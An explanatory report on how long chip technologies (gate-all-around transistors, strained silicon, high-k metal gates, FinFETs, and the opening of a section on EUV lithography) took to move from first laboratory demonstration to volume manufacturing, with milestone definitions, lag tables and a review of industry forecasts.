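# How Long New Chip Technologies Take to Get from Laboratory Demonstration to Volume Manufacturing

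## What counts as a first demonstration, and what counts as volume production?

Researchers usually publish measurements of a single new device years or decades before a manufacturer sells chips that each contain billions of such devices. The length of that interval matters to companies and governments that finance chip factories, and to people who ask when computers built on light, analog currents or thermal noise could do some of the AI work now done on ordinary digital chips. Estimates for even one technology can differ by decades, mostly because people choose different start and end events. Comparing technologies requires fixing those events first, which takes a little knowledge of how factories make chips.

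### Chip-making in brief

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain), and a third terminal, the gate, turns the current on or off. A thin insulating layer, the dielectric, separates the gate from the channel, so the gate acts only through its electric field. A voltage on the gate gathers mobile charge in the channel until a conducting path joins source and drain, and the path disappears when the voltage is removed. Ye, Ernst and Khare (2019), in *The Last Silicon Transistor*, date this basic structure to 1959 and note that a microprocessor contains billions of nearly identical copies of it. Logic chips need two types of transistor, one that conducts with negative charge carriers and one with positive, a combination called CMOS.

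Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. One wafer that IBM processed with an experimental technology held hundreds of chips, according to *Nanosheet Chips Poised to Rescue Moore's Law*. Advanced factories use wafers 300 millimeters across, while a university laboratory may use smaller wafers or pieces of them.

In lithography, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a mask's pattern onto it, using a different mask for each patterning step. Etching and deposition then turn the pattern into solid structures, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Laboratories often draw the pattern with an electron beam instead, which needs no mask but traces the features one after another. IBM's researchers did this for a set of advanced test chips in 2017, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nanosheets* described the method as too expensive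 for mass production. A laboratory can therefore make a device as small as a future product requires years before anyone can affordably make a billion of them.

A process node is one generation of a chipmaker's manufacturing process, such as 45 nm or 22 nm. The number once matched a length on the chip, but since the 1990s it has been more a label than a measurement. In IBM's "5 nm" test devices, for example, the silicon sheets that carried the current were 8 to 50 nm wide.

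Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. A researcher can publish the best device out of many, but a factory has to make nearly every transistor work on most of the chips on a wafer. At a yield of 20 percent, a company pays to make five chips for every one it can sell. Whether a process is profitable depends more on yield than on how well its best transistor performs.

### Milestones and intervals

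A technology on its way from an idea to large-scale use in data centers passes eight milestones, usually in the order below. Companies use some of these terms loosely in their announcements, so these are working definitions.

1. Proposal. Someone describes the device in a paper, a patent or a simulation, but nobody has built it.
2. First working device. A laboratory builds a device that uses the principle later manufactured, measures it and publishes the result. "First demonstration" always means this milestone.
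3. Working circuit. Several devices operate together, for example as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, or as a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters around which a signal keeps circling.
4. Test chip on full-size wafers. A development line makes large numbers of the devices on wafers of the size that factories use, and engineers can begin to measure yield.
5. Risk production. The factory makes early runs before it has fully qualified the process, and the customer bears part of the risk of poor yield.
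6. First volume product. A chip that sells in large numbers comes out of routine factory production, at a yield that makes the product pay. This is high-volume manufacturing, or HVM.
7. Industry-wide use. Several leading manufacturers make products with the technology.
8. Data-center scale. Installed AI hardware of one kind draws at least 100 megawatts in total. If each processor, with its share of cooling and networking, takes one kilowatt, that is 100,000 processors.

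Three intervals connect these points. The laboratory-to-production lag is the number of years from the first demonstration to the first product in high-volume manufacturing. The development lag ends with the same product but begins later, at the start of a committed industrial program, when a company has assigned people and money to bringing the technology into production. Scale-up time runs from the first volume product to data-center scale. Some technologies have been demonstrated but have no volume product yet. Statisticians would call these cases censored, because the years since the first demonstration give only a lower bound on the laboratory-to-production lag.

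The public record documents first demonstrations better than production dates. Demonstrations appear in dated conference and journal papers, although people disagree about which device was first. Production dates come mostly from companies, which have reasons to announce early. *The Ultimate Transistor Timeline* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2022) compares the invention dates of several transistor types with the years they became commercially available, and calls the search for the commercial dates "often a murky business". The start of a committed program is even harder to date because companies seldom publish it. A public roadmap shows only that the program had begun by the time the roadmap appeared.

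### The gate-all-around transistor and its three beginnings

The gate-all-around transistor, which chipmakers are now introducing in their most advanced processes, shows how much these choices matter. As manufacturers shortened the channel, the drain voltage began to open a conducting path below the region that the gate controls. A transistor with such a leak never switches off completely and wastes power as heat. Chipmakers first responded with the FinFET, in which the gate covers three sides of an upright silicon fin. The gate-all-around design addresses the same problem by covering the fourth side as well.

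The next difficulty is the shape of the channel. A thin wire inside a gate switches off very well but carries little current. Engineers can stack several wires, but each one adds capacitance, which slows the switching. Flat sheets provide more channel width in the same chip area, and designers can make them wide for speed or narrow for low power. Manufacturers have settled on stacks of these sheets, called nanosheets.

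Ye and colleagues explain how factories make these transistors. The factory first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium. A chemical then etches away the silicon germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended between source and drain. Next, the factory adds the dielectric by atomic layer deposition, in which gases react on every exposed surface, including the undersides of the sheets, and build up a film one atomic layer at a time. A further round of deposition fills the remaining gaps with the gate metal.

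The earliest devices looked quite different, with the gate wrapped around a standing pillar of silicon. A team at Toshiba presented this "surrounding gate transistor" in 1988 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading conference in the field. The reference list of *Hot Electron Induced Device Degradation in Gate-All-Around SOI MOSFETs* places the paper on pages 222 to 225 of that year's digest. The attraction at the time was density more than leakage. In a fuller journal account, *Impact of surrounding gate transistor (SGT) for ultra-high-density LSI's*, Takato, Sunouchi and colleagues (1991) reported that a CMOS inverter needed only half the area of one made with ordinary flat transistors. Toshiba quickly moved on to circuits. Sunouchi, Takato and colleagues (1989) described a memory cell built around the same pillar in *A surrounding gate transistor (SGT) cell for 64/256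 Mbit DRAMs*, and Nitayama, Takato and colleagues (1991) presented an inverter chain in *Multi-pillar surrounding gate transistor (M-SGT) for compact and high-speed circuits*.

Ye and colleagues instead date the first silicon device with a gate all the way around the channel to 1990, when Jean-Pierre Colinge and colleagues published a "gate-all-around device" at the same conference. Ye and colleagues do not explain why they leave out Toshiba's 1988 device. One plausible reason is that current ran vertically in the Toshiba pillar, whereas it ran along the wafer in the 1990 device, as it does in today's nanosheets. If the only criterion is that the gate surrounds the channel, 1988 is the right year. The choice changes the measured interval by two years out of more than thirty.

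A second candidate for the first demonstration came from Samsung. *A novel multibridge-channel MOSFET (MBCFET)* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2003) reported a transistor with several silicon channels, made with a conventional CMOS process. (Ye and colleagues date its unveiling to 2004, but the journal paper is from 2003.) The next spring, *Three-dimensional MBCFET as an ultimate transistor* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2004) reported measurements of a version with a channel 240 nanometers long. It took 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change the current tenfold, which is close to the theoretical minimum for a transistor of this type at room temperature. The link to production is direct, since Samsung's production transistor is still called MBCFET. In 2006 a group at CEA-Leti, a French research institute, replaced the stacked wires of earlier designs with stacked thin sheets.

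The same Samsung team described its device as "highly manufacturable" in another paper, *A novel sub-50 nm multi-bridge-channel MOSFET (MBCFET) with extremely high performance* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2004). Samsung announced its first production of such transistors 18 years later. The phrase may have been fair as a comparison with rival laboratory designs, but it is not evidence of a milestone. A French group led by STMicroelectronics was more guarded when it first got gate-all-around and ordinary transistors to work on the same chip in 2002. Monfray, Skotnicki and colleagues conceded in the abstract of *50nm* that not all issues had been solved.

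The third candidate is the stacked-nanosheet test chip that IBM presented in June 2017 with Samsung and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, after what IEEE Spectrum described as a decade of research. By then the work addressed problems that matter only to someone who intends to manufacture. Loubet, Hook and Montanini (2017) reported how to give transistors on the same chip several different switching voltages, how to keep the sheets from sticking together in long devices, and how to stop leakage beneath the lowest sheet. In a press release reproduced in I-Connect007's *IBM Research Alliance Builds New Transistor for 5nm Technology*, IBM called such chips "not too far off in the future". But the electron-beam lithography was still a laboratory method, and IBM was counting on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a cheaper method, being ready in time.

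imec (2016), a research center in Belgium, reported the first stacked-nanowire transistors of both types in one CMOS process in December 2016. A year later it announced working ring oscillators, a kind of test circuit. Toshiba had gone from its first pillar transistor to an inverter chain in about three years, while the stacked version took about fourteen years from Samsung's first device to imec's oscillators. Progress with the pillar evidently did not carry over, so a new version of a technology can start again near the first milestones even when the principle is old.

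### When did production begin?

On 30 June 2022, Samsung (2022) announced that it had started "initial production" of 3 nm chips with gate-all-around transistors. Smith (2022), in *Samsung Starts 3nm Production*, pointed out that Samsung had already been making test chips in 2021 and that it did not mention high volume, the traditional sign that a process is ready for commercial use. Samsung did not name a product, saying only that the first chips were for "high performance, low power computing" and that mobile processors would follow.

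SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*, written after the December 2022 IEDM, said that because of yield problems, high-volume chips were not expected until 2024, when they would use the second version of the process. This forecast cannot serve as a production date, but it makes it hard to count the June 2022 announcement as high-volume manufacturing. The announcement fits best somewhere between risk production and the first volume product.

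TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, made a stronger claim without issuing a press release. It stated on its website that its 2 nm process, N2, "has started volume production in 4Q25 as planned", as Tom's Hardware reported. Focus Taiwan called the update the first official confirmation and located the production at Fab 22 in Kaohsiung. Another TSMC page also gives 2025 as the year N2 entered volume production. The sources agree on the year, but all of them rely on TSMC's word. Williams's *2 nm Chip Ramp* notes that the website statement is undated and describes the production as the start of a ramp that would continue through 2026.

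Volume production starts before customers receive chips. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) expected numerous N2 products in 2026, including AMD's Venice processors for data centers. If the endpoint is a product on sale, the date is therefore 2026. The year 2025 seems the better choice for high-volume manufacturing because TSMC used the customary term and named the quarter, although it published neither wafer numbers nor yields.

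Intel's date is less firm. According to SemiAnalysis, the company's roadmap called for a gate-all-around process ready for manufacturing in 2024 and products shipping in volume in 2025. SemiAnalysis treated these years as targets and thought further delays were likely for at least two of the three manufacturers. Because they are only targets, this report lists no separate end point for Intel below, and a ramp in 2025 or 2026 would fall into the same columns as TSMC's anyway. Intel's date matters more for estimating when use became industry-wide. imec had expected Samsung, Intel, TSMC and IBM to begin a gradual move to nanosheets from 2022 or 2023, but TSMC started at the end of 2025, so industry-wide use can hardly have begun before 2026.

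### Five years or thirty-eight

Subtracting the dates gives the following lags, in years.

| Starting point | Samsung's announced start, 2022 | TSMC's volume production, 2025 | First N2 products expected, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toshiba's surrounding-gate device, 1988 | 34 | 37 | 38 |
| Samsung's multi-channel device, 2003 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Nanosheet test chips from IBM and partners, 2017 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

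All nine numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The laboratory-to-production lag as defined above is 37 years, from Toshiba's device to TSMC's volume production. It is the relevant figure for a reader who has just seen the first working device based on a new physical principle and wonders how long it could take to reach volume production.

One company took 19 years, from 2003 to 2022, to get from its own first device to its own first production run. That is close to the rule of thumb given by Sri Samavedam, a senior vice president at imec, who told SemiAnalysis that it usually takes about 20 years to get from demonstrating a concept to introducing it into manufacturing. But if the count starts with Toshiba's pillar, the same transistor took 14 years or more beyond that. A supporter of the rule could reply, with some merit, that the pillar was a different concept, since neither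 the stacking nor the method of making the sheets existed in 1988. The word "concept" is loose enough to allow both readings, so the definition of a first demonstration has to refer to a stated principle.

The eight years from 2017 to 2025 apply to a technology that already has test chips from an industrial research line. For a technology that has shown only a single working device, the same interval would give a forecast that is far too early. Conversely, a company with good test chips and a paying customer has no reason to expect a 37-year wait.

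None of the starting points in the table gives the development lag, because none marks a company's decision to manufacture. The best clue is Samsung's roadmap of May 2017, which placed the MBCFET at a planned 4 nm node. By the following year Samsung had moved the device to 3 nm, in the two variants that Clarke described in *IEDM*. It announced the start of production in June 2022, five years after the roadmap. The development lag must be longer, because the program presumably began before the roadmap and that production was not yet high-volume. Part of the five years was delay, since Samsung had originally aimed for 2021.

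The difference between at least five years and 37 years also reflects how little reason manufacturers had to make gate-all-around transistors for most of the period. Flat transistors remained the best available until about 2011, when Intel brought the first FinFETs to market, and Ye and colleagues say that FinFETs stop being sufficient at the 3 nm node. Manufacturers also lacked some of the tools, such as atomic layer deposition, which entered chip manufacturing only in the 2000s and is needed to coat the underside of the nanosheets in today's gate-all-around transistors.

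## How long did new transistors take?

Gate-all-around transistors entered volume production so recently that some of their dates may still be revised. Three earlier changes to the transistor have been documented for longer. Intel brought strained silicon into production with its 90 nm process in 2003, the high-k metal gate with its 45 nm process in 2007, and the FinFET with its 22 nm process in 2011.

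Intel introduced all three transistors, so their end dates are comparable. *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* (Bohr and Mistry, 2011) lists a new Intel process every second year from 2003 to 2011. A transistor that just missed the 45 nm process would have had to wait two years for the next one, so a difference of a year or two between their lags means little.

All three changes addressed the same problem. For decades manufacturers had made transistors faster mainly by making them smaller, which required a thinner insulator under the gate. *New Process Technologies* (Keast, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reported that this thinning had stopped in 2003 at about 1.2 nanometers, and that processor speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years. Strained silicon made transistors faster without a thinner insulator. The high-k metal gate allowed an insulator that was physically thicker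 but electrically thinner, and the FinFET changed the shape of the channel so that the gate controlled it better.

### Strained silicon

How fast a transistor switches depends partly on mobility, which is how easily charge carriers move through the silicon. Mobility had been falling as transistors shrank, because engineers added more dopant atoms (impurities that set the silicon's electrical behavior) to keep control of ever shorter channels, and these atoms scattered the carriers.

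Stretching the silicon crystal raises mobility again. In the version IEEE Spectrum's *The Amazing Vanishing Transistor Act* covered in 2002, the manufacturer grows a layer of silicon mixed with germanium on the wafer, then a thin layer of pure silicon on top. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the atoms in the mixed layer sit farther apart. The silicon above lines up with them and stretches. Atomic vibrations scatter carriers less often in the stretched crystal, and the carriers respond to an electric field as if they were lighter.

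*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay on AI timelines with a table of transistor improvements, dates the first strained-silicon prototypes to 1991 or 1992, based on a paper about electron mobility in silicon on silicon-germanium. Mobility is a property of the material, so counting this as the "first working device" is slightly generous. But the date agrees with the recollection of Paolo Gargini, then Intel's director of technology strategy, who said in Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* that research started in the early 1990s and manufacturing in the early 2000s.

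Laboratory results looked strong by 2002, when IBM reported mobility gains of 60 percent at a conference. Drive current, the transistor's output current, is a better guide to circuit speed, and its gains were smaller. AmberWave Systems, a company that licensed a version of the technique based on work at Bell Laboratories and MIT, saw 25 to 30 percent more current in transistors that conduct with electrons, but only 5 to 10 percent more in those that conduct with holes, the positive carriers. Intel put its gain at 10 to 20 percent.

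Ken Rim, who worked on strained silicon at IBM, told IEEE Spectrum that most of the boundary between the wafer and a transistor's source and drain fell inside the silicon-germanium layer that created the strain. Current leaks more easily across a boundary in that material than in pure silicon, and the boundary also has more capacitance, which slows the transistor. IBM planned to solve both problems by putting the strained layer on wafers with a buried insulating layer, and it postponed the technique to its 65 nm process.

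Intel's production transistors have silicon-germanium in the source and drain, at the two ends of the channel, instead of beneath it. Its larger crystal lattice squeezes the channel from both ends, and squeezing along the direction of the current speeds up holes, the carriers that had gained least in AmberWave's version. Only the hole-conducting transistors receive germanium, and the factory can start from ordinary wafers. Bohr and Mistry's chart credits Intel with having "invented" silicon-germanium strained silicon. Others had published on strain a decade earlier, so the claim is defensible only if it refers to this embedded form. A commentator in Semiconductor Digest agreed in 2011 that Intel had been first with the embedded form.

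The lag from laboratory to production is therefore 11 or 12 years, from 1991 or 1992 to 2003. Counting from the first device with germanium in its source and drain would give a shorter lag, but both structures use strain to raise mobility, which is the principle Intel put into production. The end date is uncertain by about a year. Peter Zeitzoff, who chaired a working group of the industry's technology roadmap, dated the first production use of strain to 2004 in his summary of the roadmap, Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008). He may have counted from when the chips went on sale.

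Intel kept developing the technique after it reached the factory. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors, Strained Silicon*, by Mistry, Allen and colleagues, gives the germanium content as 17 percent at 90 nm, 23 percent at 65 nm and 30 percent at 45 nm. At the same leakage, the hole-conducting transistors of the 45 nm process carried 51 percent more current than their predecessors, and the electron-conducting ones carried 12 percent more. Strain accounts for only part of the gain, because Intel also replaced the gate.

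### High-k metal gates

A gate and the channel beneath it form a capacitor, and the gate controls the channel more strongly when the capacitance is higher. For an insulator of thickness t, the capacitance per unit of area is

C/A = k × ε₀ / t

where ε₀ is a constant of nature and k, the dielectric constant, describes how strongly the material concentrates an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9. As long as manufacturers used it, they could raise the capacitance per unit of area only by making t smaller.

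In Intel's 90 nm process, the silicon dioxide layer between gate and channel was 1.2 nanometers thick, which IEEE Spectrum counted as five atomic layers and Keast and colleagues as three or four. A layer this thin insulates poorly because electrons can tunnel through it. An electron behaves partly as a wave that extends some distance into a barrier, so if the barrier is thin enough, the electron has a real chance of appearing on the other side. That chance grows roughly exponentially as the barrier gets thinner, so losing a single atomic layer can multiply the leakage current, which wastes power and heats the chip.

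The formula also suggests the remedy. An insulator with a larger k can be thicker and still give the same capacitance. Engineers compare such films by their equivalent oxide thickness (EOT), the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same capacitance:

EOT = t × 3.9 / k

Hafnium dioxide has a k of about 22, so a film 5.6 nanometers thick has an EOT of 5.6 × 3.9 / 22, or about 1.0 nanometer, the value Intel reported for its 45 nm process. The barrier to electrons is more than five times as thick as the equivalent silicon dioxide layer.

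The material helps less in real gates, because a thin layer of silicon oxide remains between the hafnium film and the channel. Chipworks (2013), a company that takes chips apart to study them, found roughly 1 nanometer of each layer in Intel's later 22 nm transistors. The equivalent thicknesses of stacked films add up, so this stack is physically 2 nanometers thick but has an equivalent thickness of about 1.2 nanometers (1 + 0.18, using Chipworks' rounded measurements). Leakage depends exponentially on physical thickness, so even a modest increase reduces it greatly. Mistry and colleagues reported that gate leakage at 45 nm fell by a factor of more than 25 in electron-conducting transistors and of 1,000 in hole-conducting ones, compared with the 65 nm process.

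Researchers made transistors with hafnium dioxide long before anyone needed it to reduce leakage. Witt, Huber and Delivorias (1967), in *MOS transistors with anodically formed metal oxides as gate insulators*, described a working transistor with a hafnium dioxide insulator. They chose the material for its high dielectric constant because they wanted a transistor that amplified more strongly. Leakage was not a concern, since insulators were then far too thick for electrons to tunnel through. In the mid-1970s, a research group under a US contract made hafnium dioxide transistors to resist radiation. Its report, *Sputtered Thin Film Research*, describes films that were fairly stable but slowly trapped charge at high voltages.

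In 2002, the industry wanted to use hafnium dioxide in everyday processors, but carriers moved more slowly in a channel under hafnium dioxide than under silicon dioxide. Some researchers still thought the cause was electrons getting trapped in the film. Intel later attributed the slowdown to vibrations in the high-k material that disturb the carriers. The material also tended to pin the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, so designers could not set it where they wanted.

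The gate was another obstacle. Manufacturers made gates of polysilicon, doped so heavily that it conducts almost like a metal. Under voltage, however, a layer about 0.4 to 0.5 nanometers deep at the bottom of the gate loses its mobile charge and acts as extra insulator. This hardly mattered when the oxide was thick, but it adds a third or more to the effective thickness of a 1.2-nanometer oxide. In a metal gate the layer almost disappears, because metal has so many free electrons. According to Mistry and colleagues, metal gates also fixed the pinned threshold voltage and poor mobility of high-k films. Manufacturers therefore had to introduce the new insulator and the new gate together.

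Choosing the metal was difficult. A metal's work function, which measures how strongly it holds its electrons, helps determine the threshold voltage, and the two transistor types in CMOS need different values. In the early 2000s, researchers were trying tungsten, molybdenum and an alloy of ruthenium and tantalum. The metal also had to withstand the heating step after the source and drain receive their dopants, which can exceed 1,000 degrees Celsius, hot enough to spoil many combinations of metal and insulator. Philip Wong, a research manager at IBM, thought in 2002 that high-k films might require metal gates, but added that "nobody knows the answer right now".

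Intel kept the gate metals out of the hottest step by depositing them last. The factory first lays down the hafnium-based film by atomic layer deposition and covers it with a temporary polysilicon gate. It then forms the source and drain, including the silicon-germanium for strain, and heats the wafer. Next it surrounds the temporary gates with insulator, polishes the surface until their tops are exposed and etches them away, leaving gate-shaped trenches. The factory deposits one metal in the trenches of the hole-conducting transistors and another in those of the electron-conducting ones, fills the remaining space with aluminum and polishes the surface flat. The sequence is longer than the old one, but Mistry and colleagues said the transistors needed no more masks than in the 65 nm process.

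Reliability was also a concern. Engineers had studied silicon dioxide's defects for decades, but hafnium-based films had defects of their own and had to withstand an electric field 30 percent stronger than before. Intel worked through these problems on a memory test chip with more than a billion transistors, which was fully functional in January 2006. By the time Mistry and colleagues presented the process, Intel was using it to make microprocessors in high volume and had high yields in two factories.

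The laboratory-to-production lag is 40 years, measured from the 1967 transistor to the 2007 process. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the same figure. Gargini counted from the research of the mid-1990s and got about 12 years. As with gate-all-around transistors, most of the difference comes from years when manufacturers had no reason to change, in this case because silicon dioxide was better in nearly every respect. The development lag is not known but was presumably shorter than 12 years.

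### FinFETs

Even a good insulator could not stop current from leaking through the silicon far below the gate. Chenming Hu, who led the FinFET work at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in IEEE Spectrum (2022) that the gate controls the electric potential well enough to prevent leakage within a few nanometers of the silicon surface, so the solution is to remove all the silicon deeper than that. An upright fin with the gate on its sides has no silicon far from the gate if it is about as thin as the gate is long.

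O'Reagan and Fleming (2018), in *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, trace the FinFET to Digh Hisamoto, a researcher at Hitachi in Japan. He called his device a "fully depleted lean-channel transistor", or DELTA, where "fully depleted" means that the gate's field controls the entire thickness of the silicon. O'Reagan and Fleming cite a paper from 1990, but Hisamoto had already presented the device at a conference in 1989. He built on a "trench transistor" that Texas Instruments had studied in the mid-1980s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a 1987 conference paper, two years before Hisamoto's.

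For several years there was little pressure to put the idea into production. The 1998 industry roadmap had no known solutions for the generations after 2002. In 1997 the US defense research agency DARPA had asked for proposals on transistors smaller than 25 nanometers, a size that industry planners did not expect for more than twenty years. Fabian Pease, who ran the program, partly wanted to find out whether anyone still believed in the ordinary field-effect transistor or whether devices based on more exotic physics would replace it. He received ten to twelve proposals, all for smaller versions of the ordinary transistor.

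Hu and his colleagues Jeffrey Bokor and Tsu-Jae King (later King Liu) won funding for a design with an upright fin. O'Reagan and Fleming date the research to 1996 to 1998, and the group reported its FinFET in 1999. At least eighteen students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors from industry contributed, including Hisamoto, who was on leave from Hitachi. Members of the team credited him with the basic idea, although Hu remembers sketching the fin on a long flight without reference to Japanese work. Both accounts may be true. Hisamoto had already published a working device with the gate wrapped around an upright channel, so the first demonstration is his. Berkeley's contribution was to show how the design could make transistors much smaller. In its 1999 paper, the group argued that the design could scale to 10 nanometers.

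Companies took notice quickly. IBM presented a FinFET in December 2001 that worked as well as a conventional transistor, and Intel invited the Berkeley team to speak several times in the early 2000s. In September 2002, Intel's researchers were about to describe a version with three gates. Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors* explains that early research designs often had a gate only on the two sides of the fin, while Intel's tri-gate also uses the top.

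Intel also changed the wafer. The FinFETs of 2002 were built on an insulating layer, which requires a special wafer, but Intel's production fins rise directly from ordinary silicon. Bohr and Mistry estimated that the tri-gate structure added only 2 to 3 percent to the cost of processing a wafer, compared with about 10 percent for the main rival design, a flat transistor in an extremely thin silicon film on an insulator.

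Manufacturing the fins was the hard part. Kaizad Mistry, who managed the 22 nm program, described the difficulties to the journalist David Lammers in May 2011. The gate can't fully control a fin that is too wide, and a fin that is too narrow has too much electrical resistance. The factory therefore has to keep the width and height steady across billions of fins, each narrower than the lithography equipment could print directly. The walls must also be almost exactly vertical, because current flows along them. Intel grew extra crystalline material on the source and drain, at the two ends, to reduce the resistance there, with a different recipe for each transistor type.

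Chip designers had to adapt as well. They could make a flat transistor as wide as they liked, but every fin in a process has the same dimensions, with an effective width of twice its height plus its thickness. To get more current, designers have to add whole fins, up to six under one gate. According to Lammers (2011), in *Experts*, Intel's process engineers and designers argued about the trade-off before they agreed that the improvement was worth it. Compared with the flat transistors of the 32 nm process, the new ones ran 37 percent faster at low voltage, or at the same speed on 0.8 volts instead of 1.0, which cut the power used in switching by more than half.

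Several obstacles had disappeared by the time Intel made its decision. The company found that it needed no radically new equipment. It could pattern the fins with its existing type of lithography scanner, although it had to expose more of the critical layers twice. It also had a metal gate that could go onto a three-dimensional shape. Chipworks found that the gate layers of the 22 nm transistor resembled those of the 45 and 32 nm generations, except for the metal that fills the gate. Intel had thus solved part of the FinFET's manufacturing problem in 2007, when it introduced the high-k metal gate.

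Mistry said that Intel had committed to the tri-gate transistor about four years before May 2011. This is the only reasonably firm development lag among the three cases, and it is no longer than normal for the industry. Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries told a conference in the same month that a leading-edge process took three to four years to develop, whatever transistor it contained.

Intel showed working 22 nm memory chips in September 2009 and planned production for the second half of 2011. Chipworks (2011) expected products in shops in early 2012. With 2011 as the end date, the lag from laboratory to production is 22 years, measured from Hisamoto's presentation. It would be 24 years from the paper that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose, or 12 from Berkeley's publication.

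| | Strained silicon | High-k metal gate | FinFET |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1991 or 1992 | 1967 | 1989 |
| Research aimed at the later use | early 1990s | mid-1990s | 1996–1999 |
| Large memory test chip in the production process | 2002 | January 2006 | September 2009 |
| First high-volume manufacturing | 2003 | 2007 | 2011 |
| Laboratory-to-production lag | 11–12 years | 40 years | 22 years |
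| Development lag | not known | not known | about 4 years |

The lags in the table range from 11 to 40 years, but each technology has a starting point that gives a lag of about 12 years. For strained silicon, that point is the first mobility results. For the high-k gate, it is the start of a period of research decades after the first device, and for the FinFET, it is the publication of a second, smaller device. The lags agree partly because these starting points were chosen after the fact. At each one, however, people had begun to work on the problem the technology eventually solved.

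The last stage varied less in length. In each case, Intel had a working memory chip with a very large number of transistors one to two years before volume production. Such a chip was a good sign that production was close, at least at a company that had already chosen a factory and a date.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People in the industry made many predictions about these transistors, with mixed accuracy. In 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Fujitsu researcher who expected no new silicon devices after 2004. The 1998 roadmap was more optimistic but still too slow. It set a target for 2014 of 35 nanometers, which O'Reagan and Fleming describe as a gate length. Intel reached that gate length in 2005 with its 65 nm process. The target was probably a process node, since the 250 nanometers the roadmap gave as the state of the art in 1998 was a node. Intel was early by that measure too, because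 its 32 nm process arrived in 2009, five years ahead of the target.

Forecasts could also be too pessimistic, even shortly before production began. In September 2006, Keast and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote that a high-k insulator might rescue transistor scaling "if not tomorrow, maybe in 10 years". Intel had had a working 45 nm memory chip since January 2006, and production began in 2007. The group knew the published research well, but the decisive progress was happening inside Intel, which had little reason to publish it.

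The 2007 roadmap was more accurate. According to Zeitzoff's summary in Semiconductor Digest, it placed high-k metal gates in 2008 and multiple-gate transistors, chiefly FinFETs, in 2011 for high-performance chips. Intel introduced high-k metal gates in 2007 and multiple-gate transistors in 2011. Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because when Zeitzoff's article appeared in February 2008, Intel was already selling chips with high-k metal gates and had been committed to the tri-gate transistor for months. Predicting 2011 then only required estimating the remaining development time correctly.

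The same dates were too early for the rest of the industry. The commentator who reviewed Intel's record in Semiconductor Digest in 2011 put the company a full node ahead of everyone else on high-k metal gates, so most manufacturers cannot have met the 2008 date. The roadmap also forecast flat transistors in extremely thin silicon films by 2010, but in May 2011 Hu still described their production as being in the future. For some uncertain date after 2015, the roadmap forecast new channel materials such as germanium or compound semiconductors, but the nanosheets in current gate-all-around transistors are still silicon.

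When Intel announced the tri-gate transistor in May 2011, people debated how soon others could follow. O'Reagan and Fleming quote a *New York Times* article from that year in which some competitors called the move a possibly disastrous gamble. Scott Thompson, a University of Florida professor who had managed technology programs at Intel, thought it was a triumph that rivals would need more than five years to match. He judged the tri-gate at least ten times as complex as strained silicon or the high-k metal gate. He estimated that Intel had needed eight years, perhaps more than 1,000 people, hundreds of thousands of wafers and up to $2 billion or more to develop it. He also said that no contract chipmaker had the most critical elements in production, including a gate stack deposited last.

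Intel claimed a lead of at least three years. Jim McGregor, an analyst at In-Stat, explained in Semiconductor Digest that this figure was one two-year process generation plus Intel's usual one-year lead at each node. Dean Freeman of the research firm Gartner expected TSMC to adopt FinFETs at 14 nm.

Thompson overestimated how long Intel's rivals would take. Samsung announced mass production of a phone processor with 14 nm FinFETs in February 2015, and TSMC's first FinFET process, which it called 16 nm, reached volume production later that year. Rivals thus followed Intel by three and a half to four years. Intel's claim and McGregor's arithmetic were close, and Freeman was right about the generation.

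Thompson was probably right about the difficulty and the cost, but he wrongly assumed that every follower would have to repeat Intel's eight years of work. Counting back from 2011, those years began in about 2003, shortly after Intel's first tri-gate research and four years before the commitment that Mistry described. Intel spent some of that time deciding whether the fin was worth the trouble, and its announcement settled that question for everyone else. Rivals also had earlier FinFET work to build on. IBM had shown a good FinFET ten years earlier, Hu had been TSMC's chief technology officer from 2001 to 2004, and O'Reagan and Fleming list IBM, TSMC and Samsung among the companies that patented FinFET technology. Hu expected in 2011 that TSMC would have the resources to follow. He had also gathered that Intel needed little new equipment, which meant that rivals could use largely the same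 kinds of machines.

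## Why did EUV lithography take about three decades?

Intel patterned its first FinFETs with a type of lithography scanner it already owned, but extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography required a new kind of scanner. A Japanese engineer reported the first pattern printed with EUV in 1986, and chipmakers began using it in production in 2018 and 2019. Engineers first had to develop a new light source, mirrors to replace the lenses, new masks and new light-sensitive films, and a factory needed all of them before it could use EUV.

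### How EUV light prints a pattern

The finest pattern a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics. Engineers state it as the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the illumination, the mask and the film on the wafer, and it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best 193 nm scanners have an NA of 1.35, so with a k₁ of 0.27 they print a half-pitch of about 39 nm. An EUV scanner has an NA of only 0.33, but because its wavelength is 13.5 nm, it reaches 13 nm even with a less demanding k₁ of 0.32. To make patterns that fine with 193 nm light, factories have to split them across several masks and exposures.

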